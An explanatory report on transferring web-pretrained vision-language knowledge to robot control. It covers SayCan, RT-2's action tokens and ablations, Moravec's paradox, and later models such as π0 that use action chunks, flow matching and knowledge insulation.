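# Transfer of web-scale language and vision knowledge to robot control

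## Why would a robot need knowledge from the internet?

Since 2023, robotics researchers have been building robot controllers from models first trained on text and images from the internet. They usually start with a vision-language model (VLM), a neural network trained largely on web data that takes images and text as input and produces text. They then train it on recordings of robots at work until it outputs robot actions, which makes it a vision-language-action model (VLA). Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, was the first VLA. More recently, some people have skipped this further training. In September 2026, they began connecting GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, to robot arms. Williams (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that the model could specify the gripper's positions itself, though with pauses of several seconds between movements.

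Both approaches depend on web knowledge carrying over to manipulation, which means moving and changing objects with a robot's arm, gripper or hand. How much carries over depends on the part of the task.

### One command, from image to movement

One instruction that Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) gave their robot in *RT-2* was "put strawberry into the correct bowl". The robot had a camera image, the sentence, and an arm ending in a gripper. Part of the task was to work out which object was the strawberry and which bowl was correct. The instruction didn't specify the bowl, but the intended one contained similar fruit, so the system had to relate the strawberry to what the bowls already held.

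None of this moves the robot's arm. The gripper still has to approach the strawberry from a side where its fingers fit, close far enough to hold it without crushing it, carry it over the rim and let go at the right moment. Each command to RT-2's robot specified a change in the position and rotation of the end-effector (the gripper at the end of the arm) and how far the gripper should open.

*Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes robot control as a closed loop in which sensors measure the scene, a model selects an action, a controller turns it into motor commands, and the result changes what the sensors measure next. The loop is necessary because a single image can show an object's shape but leave its mass, friction and state of contact uncertain, and the object may move before the arm reaches it. The robot can get some of the missing information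 only by touching things, for example by giving an object a small push to see how it responds to force. Failures are also ambiguous. If the gripper closes on nothing, the position estimate may have been out of date, the grasp unsuitable, or the motion too late.

It helps to separate understanding (which object, which place, in what order) from execution (approach, grip, force, timing). Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured the two separately in *From Intention to Execution*. They ran several robot models through 50 simulated tasks and recorded whether the gripper ever came close to the right object, whether it grasped it, and whether the robot finished the task. One of the models was π0, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence that the researchers had fine-tuned on a public robot dataset. It came close to the right object in 84.5% of attempts, grasped it in 54.4% and finished the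 task in 30.4%.

The 84.5% probably overstates how well the model understood its instructions. Many of the scenes held only the object to be moved and its destination, and briefly passing near the right object counted as reaching it. When the researchers combined distracting objects with instructions that required common sense, the figure fell to 38.9%. Still, the drop from 84.5% for reaching an object to 54.4% for grasping it is hard to attribute to anything but execution.

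### How a robot learns a movement

A policy is the program or network that turns a robot's instruction and sensor readings into its next action. Engineers can write one by hand, but the policies in this report are neural networks that learn mostly from demonstrations, which are recorded examples of a task being done, usually by a person steering the robot. Collecting demonstrations takes a lot of work. In *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022), operators held virtual-reality controllers whose movements the robot's gripper copied, and it took 11 months to collect 68,000 demonstrations with 10 robots. The team also let partly trained policies attempt the tasks alone, and kept 12,000 successful attempts out of 276,000.

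Learning from recordings of this kind is called imitation learning. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes its simplest form, behavior cloning, as ordinary supervised learning. Researchers collect a dataset of expert demonstrations, choose a network π with adjustable parameters θ, and tune θ to minimize a loss over the dataset. For a robot that takes instructions, the loss is the sum of L(π(o, ℓ), a) over every recorded moment, where o is what the robot sensed, ℓ is the instruction, a is the action the demonstrator took, and L is the penalty for predicting a different action.

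This procedure does not give the robot the demonstrator's reasons, or the right action in a situation that no demonstrator met. The textbook lists covariate shift as one of the main obstacles to relying on cloned policies. A small error puts the arm somewhere the demonstrations never went, which makes the network's next prediction worse, and the errors accumulate.

Demonstrations are also tied to an embodiment, meaning a particular robot body with its own joints, sensors and hand. A motion that suits one arm may be impossible for another, so recordings from one robot may not be useful for a different one.

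Researchers grade a policy by its success rate, the share of attempts that end with the task done. People often judge whether an attempt succeeded. Ahn and colleagues, for example, showed each attempt to three raters and required two of them to agree. To interpret a success rate, readers need to know how far the test departed from the training. In-distribution tests resemble the training data without replaying it exactly. For example, Brohan and colleagues varied the placement of objects, the time of day and the robot's position when they tested RT-2 on familiar tasks. Out-of-distribution tests differ from the training data in some respect, such as a new object, an unfamiliar room or an unusual wording. In a zero-shot test, the robot attempts a task without demonstrations of it or training on it.

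The labels "zero-shot" and "unseen" have narrow meanings in these studies. Ahn and colleagues call their results zero-shot because the system was not trained on the long instructions, although the robot had practiced picking up objects in a copy of the same kitchen. Fang and colleagues call an object "unseen" if it was missing from their fine-tuning data, because they could not check the private data that π0's maker had used to train it.

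### What the web records and what it leaves out

A vision-language model (VLM) learns from images paired with text, such as captions or questions and answers. To predict the text, it has to learn what things look like, what people call them, which of them belong together and what people use them for. A robot can use this kind of knowledge to put the strawberry in the right bowl.

Internet data contains very little about forces, joint positions or motor commands. A photograph of a hand around a mug shows one grip that works, but not how hard the fingers press or how they got there. As Gao and colleagues put it, recognizing a new cup does not establish how to grip it.

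There is also far less robot data than web data. The pretrained vision-language model inside RT-2 learned mostly from WebLI, a collection of about 10 billion image-text pairs in 109 languages. Google kept only the 1 billion or so pairs in which image and text matched best. The robot data came from an earlier Google project, described in *RT-1* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2022). *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2023), a survey, puts that dataset at over 130,000 recorded episodes of more than 700 tasks, which 13 robots took 17 months to produce.

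There were more than 7,000 image-text pairs from the web for every robot demonstration. The ratio is crude, because a demonstration contains many camera frames, each with an action attached, while a web pair is one picture and some text. Variety may be the better comparison, since the pairs came from all over the web, while the demonstrations came from an office kitchen and covered a handful of skills, such as picking things up, knocking them over and opening drawers.

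Robot data is harder to gather than web pages because each attempt takes time, equipment and often a person to reset the scene, and a failed attempt may break something. Brohan and colleagues thought robot data was unlikely to match the volume of web data in the near future. According to Google DeepMind's *RT-2* announcement page, without knowledge from the web, robots would have to collect data first-hand for every object, environment, task and situation. If a robot can learn about objects from the web, it only needs demonstrations to learn how to move.

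### Moravec's paradox

Long before anyone trained a model on web data, roboticists had noticed that reasoning is easier for machines than movement. This observation is now called Moravec's paradox, after Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University, who gave its best-known statement. In *Robots That Rove*, Moravec (1984) recalled the first systems, from around 1965, that connected a camera and a mechanical arm to a computer. With luck, they could sometimes find and grab a bright block on a dark table, while programs on weaker computers had already done well at chess, geometry and calculus.

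Moravec (1991) observed in *The Universal Robot* that Carnegie Mellon had produced two desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level when someone typed in the moves, while the robotics of the day could offer only a complex and unreliable machine for moving the pieces. Moravec concluded that "reasoning is much easier than perceiving and acting" and offered an evolutionary explanation. Animals have depended on seeing and moving to survive for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain are efficiently organized for it. Rational thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are not very good at it, though they had no competition until computers came along. Moravec estimated that the average computer of 1991 was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about level in narrow areas such as chess, and a million times less capable at perceiving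 and controlling movement in the real world.

In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects that nobody has tested the claim. He argues that researchers pay little attention to the many tasks that are easy or hard for both people and machines, so the tasks that remain are bound to look like a paradox. He adds that computer vision was a standard example of a skill machines could not master until deep learning transformed object recognition around 2012 and 2013.

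Progress in machine vision counts against treating Moravec's paradox as a law of nature, but it also suggests why movement might lag. Moravec treated seeing and moving as one ancient skill. People have since put billions of labeled pictures online, which show a good deal about what things look like and almost nothing about how to handle them. On this reading, how hard a skill is for a machine depends partly on how much of it people have written down or photographed, and the explanation need not involve evolution. Moravec also expected robots to acquire animal-like motor skills first and human-like reasoning only in the 2030s, whereas web-trained models came to robotics with some reasoning ability before they had motor skills.

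### A planner on top, controllers underneath

If reasoning comes more easily than movement, an obvious design is to have one program plan and others control movement. Shakey, a mobile robot that the research institute SRI built around 1970, worked this way. Moravec recalled that its creators cared mainly about logical planning and left control and vision mostly to staff engineers and undergraduates. The vision program took about an hour to find a block and a ramp in a simple scene.

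SayCan, which Ahn and colleagues built at Google in 2022, used a large language model to plan a robot's actions. The robot had a fixed list of skills, each with a controller and a short description such as "pick up the sponge". Given a person's instruction i, the language model estimated p(ℓ | i), the probability that the skill with description ℓ was a sensible next step. A separate value function, trained by trial and error in simulation, estimated p(c | s, ℓ), the probability that the skill would succeed in the current situation s. SayCan multiplied the two probabilities, ran the skill with the highest product, added that step to the language model's prompt and repeated the process until "done" scored highest. When asked for help with a spill, a language model on its own might propose a vacuum cleaner that the robot does not have, whereas SayCan planned to find a sponge, pick it up and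 bring it over.

Ahn and colleagues tried 101 instructions in a copy of an office kitchen. SayCan chose a valid sequence of skills for 84% of them and completed 74%. In the real kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%. When they replaced their language model, PaLM, with a weaker one called FLAN, SayCan chose a valid sequence for only 70% of the instructions in the copied kitchen and completed 61%. They took this as a sign that progress in language models would lead to progress in robotics.

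SayCan's robot completed more instructions with PaLM than with FLAN, a weaker language model, but only because PaLM produced more correct plans. The robot was about equally good at carrying out a correct plan with either model. It completed 74 instructions for every 84 it planned correctly with PaLM (88%), and 61 for every 70 with FLAN (87%). The gap between planning and execution was wider for drawers. When the team added skills for opening and closing them, SayCan planned all 21 test requests correctly but completed only a third.

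In SayCan, nothing the language model PaLM had learned from the web could alter how the robot's arm moved. The policy for picking things up had learned from robot demonstrations, though it used a small pretrained language network to encode its short commands. A conventional motion planner handled putting things down, and a conventional navigation system drove the robot to places already on its map. Ahn and colleagues called the range and capabilities of these skills the "primary bottleneck" of the system. A year later, RT-2 removed the division between the language model and the skills by training a single vision-language model to output the robot's movements directly.

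Once one network both interprets the instruction and moves the arm, the claim that web knowledge helps robots can mean several things, and a plain success rate does not distinguish them. Suppose a robot that has never handled a strawberry puts one in the correct bowl, using a grasp it has practiced thousands of times on other objects. That is evidence about choosing, and it leaves open whether the web contributed anything to the grasp. To find out whether pretraining makes movements easier to learn, researchers have to give the same demonstrations to a model with web pretraining and to one without. And a test of new movement needs an action missing from every demonstration, such as twisting off the stem when no operator ever recorded a twist. The questions are therefore these:

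1. Does web knowledge help a robot choose what to do?
2. Does it help a robot learn a movement from fewer examples?
3. Does it let a robot perform a movement it has never practiced?

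## How did RT-2 turn a vision-language model into a robot controller?

RT-2 controls a robot by outputting its movements as text. Brohan and colleagues started with PaLI-X and PaLM-E, two vision-language models Google had already trained, and trained them further to answer questions about what the robot should do next. Researchers call the pretrained model inside a vision-language-action model (VLA) its backbone.

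Both backbones convert an image into a series of vectors, which a language network processes together with the words of the question. The network then writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a number from a fixed vocabulary. The largest version of RT-2 used a PaLI-X model with 55 billion parameters, about 22 billion for processing images and 32 billion for language. Smaller versions used a 5-billion-parameter PaLI-X and a 12-billion-parameter PaLM-E. The team added no parameters to any of these models, so RT-2 had to learn to move an arm using the same parameters that held its knowledge from the web.

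### Writing a movement as eight numbers

Each command to the robot consists of eight whole numbers. The first sets whether the task continues or ends. The next three change the gripper's position along three axes, three more change its rotation, and the last sets how far the gripper opens.

Positions and angles can take any value, but a model's vocabulary is finite, so the researchers divided the range of each of the seven continuous quantities into 256 equal bins and represented each value by its bin number. They took this scheme from RT-1, Google's 2022 robot policy. PaLI-X already had a separate token for every integer up to 1,000. PaLM-E did not, so the researchers reassigned its 256 least-used tokens to the bin numbers.

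Bins have an advantage when demonstrators do the same task differently. Suppose some operators reach around a can from the left and others from the right. A policy that predicts a single value, with some spread around it, may average the two routes and steer into the can. A policy that uses bins can give both routes a high probability and then choose one. When Brohan and colleagues replaced RT-1's bins with a continuous prediction centered on one value, its success rate fell from 97% to 68% on trained tasks and from 76% to 43% on new instructions. Later VLAs use other methods to produce continuous motion.

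Each training example for RT-2 pairs a camera image and a question with an answer. The question has a fixed form, such as "what action should the robot take to pick apple?", and the answer is the demonstrator's command, a₁ to a₈. Training adjusts the model to minimize

−Σ log p(aₖ | o, ℓ, a₁, …, aₖ₋₁), summed over k = 1 to 8,

where o is the image and ℓ the instruction. This is behavior cloning again, with the penalty now depending on how much probability the model gives to each correct token. The formula treats the bins as unrelated labels. If the correct bin is 128, probability wasted on bin 129 costs as much as probability wasted on bin 5, so the model has to learn from the data that neighboring numbers mean similar movements.

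A language model could still answer a question about the robot with an ordinary word, which no motor controller could execute. To prevent this, the researchers restricted RT-2 to valid action tokens when it was controlling the robot. It could use its full vocabulary when answering questions about pictures.

### Decoding a command

One of the commands that Brohan and colleagues give as an example is "1 128 124 136 121 158 111 255". It goes with the instruction "I'm hungry" and a plan to pick up a chocolate snack bar. To turn a bin number k back into a movement, the robot's software needs the lowest and highest values that the bins cover:

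value = low + (k + 0.5) × (high − low) / 256.

The formula returns the center of the bin. PyTorch's *VocabTailActionTokenizer*, software for a later VLA called OpenVLA, decodes similar bins this way. The ranges in the table below are illustrative assumptions of ±10 cm for each change of position and ±45 degrees for each rotation.

| Number | What it controls | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Continue or end the task | Continue |
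| 128 | Change in position, x | +0.4 mm |
| 124 | Change in position, y | −2.7 mm |
| 136 | Change in position, z | +6.6 mm |
| 121 | Change in rotation, x | −2.3° |
| 158 | Change in rotation, y | +10.7° |
| 111 | Change in rotation, z | −5.8° |
| 255 | Gripper | One end of its range |

The first number, 1, presumably means "continue", since all the published examples begin with it, even those where the robot is just starting to move. The last number, a gripper value of 255, could mean fully open or fully closed. Brohan and colleagues call this value the gripper's "extension", but TensorFlow's *fractal20220817 data*, which documents the robot recordings, labels the same quantity "closedness". If RT-2 kept the convention of its training data, the gripper is closing.

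On these assumptions, the command moves the gripper about 7 mm and tilts it by roughly 11 degrees, a small part of picking up a snack bar. None of its eight numbers specifies a force. The robot carries out the command, takes another picture and sends it to the model for the next command.

The model had to learn from the demonstrations that 158 in the sixth position tilts this robot's gripper, because web pages don't contain this information. TensorFlow describes the movements as relative to the robot's base, so the model also had to learn how distances in the camera image correspond to distances from the base, which it could learn only from the demonstrations.

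### Mixing robot data with web data

Brohan and colleagues preferred to train RT-2 by co-fine-tuning, their term for continuing to train a backbone on robot data mixed with the original web data. They also tried the simplest method, which was to use robot data alone. Because robot commands are text, a single batch can contain a captioned photograph, a question about a picture and a moment from a demonstration, all with the same kind of loss. They hoped that keeping the web data would stop the model from forgetting what it had learned from the web, a problem that later VLAs addressed in other ways.

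RT-2 sampled robot data far more heavily than its share of the total data. Robot data made up about 50% of the training examples for PaLI-X and 66% for PaLM-E. The largest model trained for 80,000 steps with 2,048 examples per step, so it processed about 82 million robot examples, or more than 600 for every demonstration in RT-1's dataset. People needed only two to four seconds to carry out a typical instruction, so the model must have seen the same moments many times.

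The 55-billion-parameter model was too large to run on a computer on the robot, so the researchers ran it on Google's AI chips in a data center and sent images and commands over the network. The robot received one to three commands a second, or about five with the 5-billion-parameter version. RT-1 has only 35 million parameters, and its neural network computes a command in about 15 milliseconds, though its designers ran it at three commands a second. At one command a second, a can that starts to tip may fall over before the model receives another image.

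### What RT-2 could do that RT-1 could not

Brohan and colleagues ran about 6,000 trials with RT-2 and several other policies, all trained on the same robot data. They first tested the policies on more than 200 instructions from the training set, then on more than 280 tasks with new objects, backgrounds or surroundings. Most of the new tasks still involved picking things up and moving them. The table gives success rates in percent.

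| Test | RT-1 | RT-2 with PaLI-X (55B) | RT-2 with PaLM-E (12B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained tasks | 92 | 91 | 93 |
| New objects, easier | 31 | 70 | 84 |
| New objects, harder | 43 | 62 | 76 |
| New backgrounds, easier | 71 | 96 | 75 |
| New backgrounds, harder | 9 | 48 | 71 |
| New surroundings, easier | 26 | 63 | 36 |
| New surroundings, harder | 14 | 35 | 33 |
| Average of the six new conditions | 32 | 62 | 62 |

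On trained tasks, RT-2 was no better than RT-1. RT-1 already succeeded 92% of the time, which left little room for improvement, but the result provides no evidence that a web-trained backbone made practiced movements more reliable. RT-2 did better when something in the scene was unfamiliar. Its advantage was largest with the harder backgrounds, where the objects were also new, such as an egg separator or an octopus toy. In the hardest surroundings, an office desk with monitors and stationery, both versions of RT-2 still failed about two thirds of the time.

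RT-1 scored much higher in its own paper, 76% on "unseen" instructions, but those instructions only recombined verbs and objects from the training data. For example, the robot might never have practiced picking up an orange, but it had picked up other things and had moved oranges. In the RT-2 tests, many of the objects were new.

The researchers wrote 38 more instructions to test for knowledge that could hardly have come from the demonstrations. Some involved symbols ("move coke can near 3"). Others involved reasoning, including arithmetic, logos, nutrition and foreign languages. The rest asked the robot to move a can to a picture of a particular person, such as Taylor Swift. Across the three categories, RT-2 averaged 60% success with PaLI-X and 40% with PaLM-E, compared with 17% for RT-1. The PaLI-X version scored 82% on symbols, 53% on recognizing people and 46% on reasoning.

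RT-1 may have scored 17% without understanding any of these instructions, because a robot that carries the can to a random picture will sometimes pick the right one.

Each model attempted each instruction five times, which is enough to establish the overall gap but not to support finer comparisons. On the four arithmetic instructions, PaLM-E succeeded in seven of 20 attempts (35%) and PaLI-X in five of 20 (25%). Brohan and colleagues attribute this difference to PaLM-E's pretraining, which had made it better at calculation. They may be right, but the difference is only two successes.

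### Did the gain come from the web or from the model's size?

Comparing RT-2 with RT-1 is a poor way to measure the effect of web data, because the models differ in more than their pretraining. The largest RT-2 has over 1,500 times as many parameters as RT-1, and any network of that size might have handled new objects better, even without web data.

RT-1 also benefited from web data. Before its image network learned from any robot data, it had learned to classify photographs from ImageNet, a standard labeled collection. When Brohan and colleagues removed this pretraining, RT-1's success rate fell from 76% to 43% on new instructions, but only from 97% to 84% on trained tasks. Comparing RT-1 with RT-2 therefore compares a modest amount of pretraining on images with a very large amount on images and text.

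The ablations of RT-2, which remove or change one part of the system and keep the rest, are better evidence. Brohan and colleagues trained the 5-billion-parameter PaLI-X network in three ways: starting from random parameters, fine-tuning the pretrained backbone on robot data only, and co-fine-tuning it on both kinds of data. They trained the 55-billion-parameter version in the last two ways. The table gives average success in the six new conditions.

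| Training | 5 billion parameters | 55 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 9% | Not trained |
| Pretrained, then robot data only | 42% | 52% |
| Pretrained, then robot and web data | 44% | 63% |

The first two models in the 5-billion-parameter column have the same architecture and size, but the one trained on web data before robot data succeeded more than four times as often, so size alone cannot explain the difference. The large network trained from scratch did worse than the much smaller RT-1. Its success rate was 46% with the easier new backgrounds (which mostly involved familiar objects), 10% with the harder new objects, and 0% in the other four conditions.

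Still, the 33-point gap probably exaggerates how much web knowledge helps a robot. A 5-billion-parameter network is large to train from scratch on 130,000 demonstrations, and it may not have learned even the trained tasks properly, which the ablations did not test. RT-1's size suits the data better, and the pretrained 5-billion-parameter model scored 10 points above RT-1's 32%. The ablations therefore show clearly that pretraining helps a large network cope with unfamiliar scenes, but they are less clear about how much better it makes that network than the best small one.

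Keeping web data during fine-tuning helped less than starting from a pretrained model. It raised the smaller model's average success rate by two percentage points, but individual results were mixed. Success with the easier new objects rose from 24% to 60%, while success with the harder backgrounds fell from 50% to 29%. The benefit was more consistent at 55 billion parameters. Brohan and colleagues attribute this to the model forgetting less of what it learned in pretraining. The results are consistent with that explanation, but they did not measure forgetting directly.

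The RT-2 paper also tests more limited ways of supplying web knowledge. VC-1 and R3M are image networks that other researchers had pretrained for robotics. With RT-1's action network attached, they averaged only 10% and 12% in the new conditions, but they were also much worse than RT-1 at the trained tasks, so the problem may have been a poor fit with the rest of the policy. Another system, MOO, used a vision-language model only to mark the right object with a colored pixel and left the movement to a separate policy. It reached 58% on the easier new objects, compared with 31% for RT-1 and 70% for the PaLI-X version of RT-2. A good part of RT-2's advantage on these objects may therefore come from identifying which object the instruction refers to.

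PaLM-E's pretraining included images of robots, used for questions about planning, and some of these could resemble the test scenes. None of the images came with the low-level commands that RT-2 had to produce, but the results with PaLI-X are still a cleaner test of knowledge from the web.

### Is "emergent" the right word?

Brohan and colleagues call the abilities in the 38 extra tests emergent, meaning that they go beyond the demonstrations in the robot data and come from pretraining on the web. The abilities fit that definition because no operator had shown the robot how to respond to a logo or a picture of a celebrity, and the policies without a vision-language backbone mostly failed.

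In research on language models, "emergent" often refers to an ability that small models lack and larger ones suddenly have. The RT-2 experiments provide no evidence of this, because the researchers did not run the 38 instructions on two sizes of the same backbone. They did compare sizes in the tests with new objects and scenes, where the co-fine-tuned model's success rate rose from 44% to 63% with the larger backbone, but the smaller model could already do those tasks to some extent.

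The backbones had already learned about digits, logos and famous faces from web data, and the demonstrations supplied the movements. RT-2 connected the two, which was not guaranteed. A network could have learned to name Taylor Swift in a photograph and to move cans on a familiar command without ever combining these abilities. "Transfer", the word Brohan and colleagues use in their title, describes this result more precisely than "emergence" does.

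The transfer was also incomplete. RT-2 with PaLI-X succeeded only a quarter of the time when the instruction required simple arithmetic, such as moving a banana to the sum of two plus one. The model could have failed at the calculation, at finding the right number on the table, or at moving the banana there. Asking the backbone the same questions in words would have helped to separate these causes.

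### Planning in words before moving

Brohan and colleagues also trained the PaLM-E version of RT-2 to write a short plan before each command. This is a form of chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. They added a plan to the training examples, so that "I'm hungry" was followed by "pick rxbar chocolate" and then the eight numbers, and trained the model on these for a few hundred more training steps. Since each new token depends on the ones before it, the plan can influence the movement.

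When someone said they were sleepy and wanted a drink to help, the model planned to pick up a can of Red Bull. It chose the snack bar when asked to pick the object that was different from the others. When asked what might be useful for hammering a nail, it answered "rocks", and the robot picked one up.

The division of labor resembles SayCan's. However, SayCan's language model received only text, and RT-2 can also use images of the scene when it plans. Brohan and colleagues report these results as examples without success rates, so they show that the method can work but not how often.

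### No new motions

The robot picked up the rock but did not hammer anything. Brohan and colleagues report that web pretraining did not give the robot "any ability to perform new *motions*". Pretraining only let it apply skills from its demonstrations to new situations.

Those skills were narrow. Of the 735 trained instructions that Brohan and colleagues list, 713 involve picking something up, moving it near something else, or moving it into or out of a container. The other 22 involve standing things upright, knocking them over, or opening and closing drawers. All 38 instructions in the tests of symbols, reasoning and recognition required only picking up, moving or pushing an object.

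RT-2 had learned from many demonstrations of putting objects into containers. The web could add the knowledge that an empty chip bag is trash and belongs in the bin. Google's publicity was less careful about the distinction between these two sources. Vanhoucke (2023), in *Speaking robot*, wrote that RT-2 has an idea of how to throw away trash, although it has "never been trained to take that action".

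In separate experiments, Brohan and colleagues tested a smaller model, with 3 billion parameters, on Language-Table, a setup in which an arm pushes objects around a table. The model's commands were just two numbers for movement across the surface. These experiments produced the clearest failures, but in simulation the model succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 77% for the best earlier system. On a real table, it could push a ketchup bottle to a blue cube, although the cube was the only object there that had appeared in its training data.

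The model did less well with a pen and a banana. The arm went to the correct object in both cases, so the model had identified the right object from the instruction. But the pen rolled off the table when the arm pushed it, and the model could not control the motion of the banana, whose center of mass was far from the point of contact. The training data for this setup contained a small set of blocks, which respond to a push quite differently. The backbone may well have learned from web text that pens roll, but the model did not adjust its push accordingly.

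RT-2 also did poorly at grasping objects by a particular part, such as a handle, and at wiping with a towel, using tools and folding. Brohan and colleagues list these failures without saying how many attempts they made, so the evidence for them is weaker than the evidence for RT-2's successes. Their scored tests did include a few verbs outside the list of trained skills. At the office desk, nine of the 33 instructions told the robot to push something to one side or point at it. The paper combines the results for these instructions with the rest, so they don't show whether RT-2 managed any movement that was really new.

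RT-1 had the same limitation. Brohan and colleagues wrote in 2022 that it could combine familiar concepts but not produce a completely new motion. RT-2 replaced RT-1's small image network with a backbone of up to 55 billion parameters, which greatly widened the range of instructions and objects the robot could handle but apparently did not expand its repertoire of movements.

The RT-2 team suspected that the robot data was to blame because it contained too few kinds of skill. An experiment with RT-1 lends this some support. When the researchers removed a quarter of the tasks but kept 97% of the data, average success under unfamiliar conditions fell from 73% to 54%, almost as far as when they kept every task but removed half the data. The variety of tasks therefore mattered more than the amount of data. Most of the variety in the dataset came from different objects, though, so the experiment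 does not show how many kinds of movement a robot must practice before it can produce a new one. The team proposed looking for new skills in videos of people, and Google soon trained a successor, RT-2-X, on demonstrations from other robots.

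## How do later models keep web knowledge while moving quickly and smoothly?

RT-2 sent its robot between one and five commands a second, each made of eight tokens. That was enough for picking up a can, but folding a shirt or wiping a table takes continuous motion. Training on robot data could also erase what RT-2's backbone had learned from the web. Mixing web data into that training had a clear benefit only for the largest model.

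Later researchers made robots move faster and more smoothly by attaching a second network to the backbone to handle movement. In experiments at Physical Intelligence, the company that developed π0, adding this network worsened the loss of web knowledge.

### Predicting a second of movement at once

Many VLAs since RT-2 predict an action chunk, a short sequence of commands computed together. π0.5, which Physical Intelligence released in April 2025, controls robots with two arms, a wheeled base and an adjustable torso. The robot receives 50 commands a second, each consisting of 18 or 19 numbers. According to the company's announcement, *π0.5* (2025), the model predicts 50 commands at a time, enough for one second of movement.

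If each number takes one token, a chunk of H commands with d numbers each takes H × d tokens. One second of movement, at 50 commands per second and 18 numbers per command, takes 900 tokens. The 5-billion-parameter version of RT-2 produced about 40 tokens a second, so it would need more than 20 seconds to generate that second of movement.

OpenVLA, an open-source model from 2024, used the same kind of tokens as RT-2. Physical Intelligence's *VLAs that Train Fast, Run Fast, and Generalize Better* (2025) calls these tokens slow and too crude for precise tasks. If 256 bins cover a range of 20 cm, each bin is about 0.8 mm wide, which hardly matters when picking up a can but could matter when inserting a plug.

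FAST, a method from January 2025, compresses the tokens. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. A discrete cosine transform rewrites each joint's values over the whole chunk as a mixture of slow and fast waves. Smooth movements consist mostly of slow waves, so many of the numbers for fast waves round to zero. Byte-pair encoding, which language models also use for text, then replaces common runs of numbers with single tokens. Physical Intelligence reports that FAST made training five times faster.

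However, a model that uses FAST still has to generate its tokens one at a time. π0-FAST, a version of π0 that uses these tokens, took about 750 milliseconds to predict one second of movement on an RTX 4090 graphics card.

Chunks also make a robot slower to react. If a cup slips just after a one-second chunk begins, the robot may carry on as if still holding it. *π0.7*, by Ai, Amin and colleagues, describes an April 2026 successor to π0.5 that therefore uses only the first 15 or 25 of a chunk's 50 commands before switching to a new chunk, which takes 0.3 or 0.5 seconds on most of their robots. The model computes the next chunk while the arm is moving, and its training simulates delays of up to 240 milliseconds so that the new chunk continues smoothly from the old one.

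### From random noise to a movement

π0, from October 2024, produces its movements with an action expert, a smaller network attached to the backbone that outputs continuous numbers instead of tokens. In π0.5, the backbone has about 3 billion parameters and the action expert 300 million. The backbone processes the images and the instruction, and the expert reads the resulting features.

The expert learns by flow matching, a method of turning random noise into something that resembles the training data. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ScaleVLA*, use a standard version. They take a demonstrated chunk A, draw random noise ε of the same size from a normal distribution, and choose a time τ between 0 and 1. They then mix the two:

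A_τ = (1 − τ)ε + τA.

At τ = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the demonstration. In between, it moves in a straight line with velocity A − ε. The network v_θ receives the mixture, the time, the backbone's features Z and the robot's state s. Training minimizes the average of

‖v_θ(A_τ, τ, Z, s) − (A − ε)‖².

Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, write the target velocity with the opposite sign, but the method is the same.

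When the robot is working, the expert has no demonstration to aim at, so it starts from fresh noise and follows its own predicted velocity in a few steps. Suppose a chunk contains a single number, every demonstration in this situation has the value 0.8, and the noise is −0.4. The velocity is then 1.2. Four steps, each covering a quarter of the time, take the value from −0.4 to −0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and finally 0.8.

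Like RT-2's bins, flow matching can cope with demonstrations that disagree. Suppose again that half the operators steer left around a can (−1) and half steer right (+1). The squared error makes the network learn an average velocity, not an average route, and this velocity depends on the current mixture. Since ε = (A_τ − τA) / (1 − τ), the ideal prediction is

v = (Ā − A_τ) / (1 − τ),

where Ā is the average of the demonstrations that could have produced the current mixture, weighted by how likely each one is. The table follows this ideal network from a starting noise of 0.6, with rounded values.

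| Time τ | Current value | Average demonstration Ā | Velocity | Value after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.00 | −0.60 | 0.45 |
| 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.20 | −0.34 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| 0.75 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 2.02 | 1.00 |

Pure noise contains no information about the route, so the first step moves the value toward the average, 0, but the value stays positive. As the share of noise shrinks, a positive mixture becomes much more likely to have come from +1 than from −1. By the last step, it almost certainly came from +1, so the value ends there. A starting noise of −0.6 would have ended at −1. The robot therefore takes one route or the other, depending on the starting noise.

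In practice, the action expert only approximates this ideal, and it refines all the numbers in a chunk together. Black and colleagues use 10 refinement steps, Ai and colleagues five, and Yu and colleagues four. Only the action expert has to run at every step, because the backbone's features stay the same between steps. As a result, π0 can produce about 10 chunks a second, compared with 1.3 for π0-FAST.

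π0 also does well on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. In the published results that Yu and colleagues collected, π0 averages 94.2% success and OpenVLA 76.5%. The difference is largest on the long tasks, where π0 succeeds 85.2% of the time and OpenVLA 53.7%. Driess and colleagues list 60.2% for π0-FAST on the same long tasks. Comparing π0 with π0-FAST is more informative about the effect of action format, because OpenVLA and π0 also differ in other ways.

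### What each design does to the backbone

A network learns from gradients, which measure how a small change in each parameter would change the loss. In π0, the gradients pass back through the action expert and into the backbone. But the expert starts with random parameters, so early in training the backbone is updated with gradients from a network that cannot yet produce useful actions. Driess and colleagues argue that these gradients damage what the backbone has already learned, especially its response to language.

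One way to protect web knowledge is to freeze the backbone and train only the expert. When Driess and colleagues tried this, the robot scored 0%. They attributed this to the backbone never having trained on robot data, which left its features without information the expert needed. However, ScaleVLA works with a frozen backbone and a 32-layer action network.

Driess and colleagues' own method, knowledge insulation, lets the expert use the backbone's features but treats them as constants when computing the expert's gradients, so errors in the continuous movement cannot change the backbone. They train the backbone to predict the same movements as FAST tokens, alongside captions, questions about pictures and other web data. The expert has no access to the FAST tokens, because they encode the movement it must predict. After training, the expert alone generates the robot's movements.

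| Design | Source of movement | What changes the backbone |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | One token per number | Errors in action tokens |
| π0-FAST | Compressed tokens | Errors in action tokens |
| π0 | Action expert | The expert's gradients |
| Frozen backbone | Action expert | Nothing |
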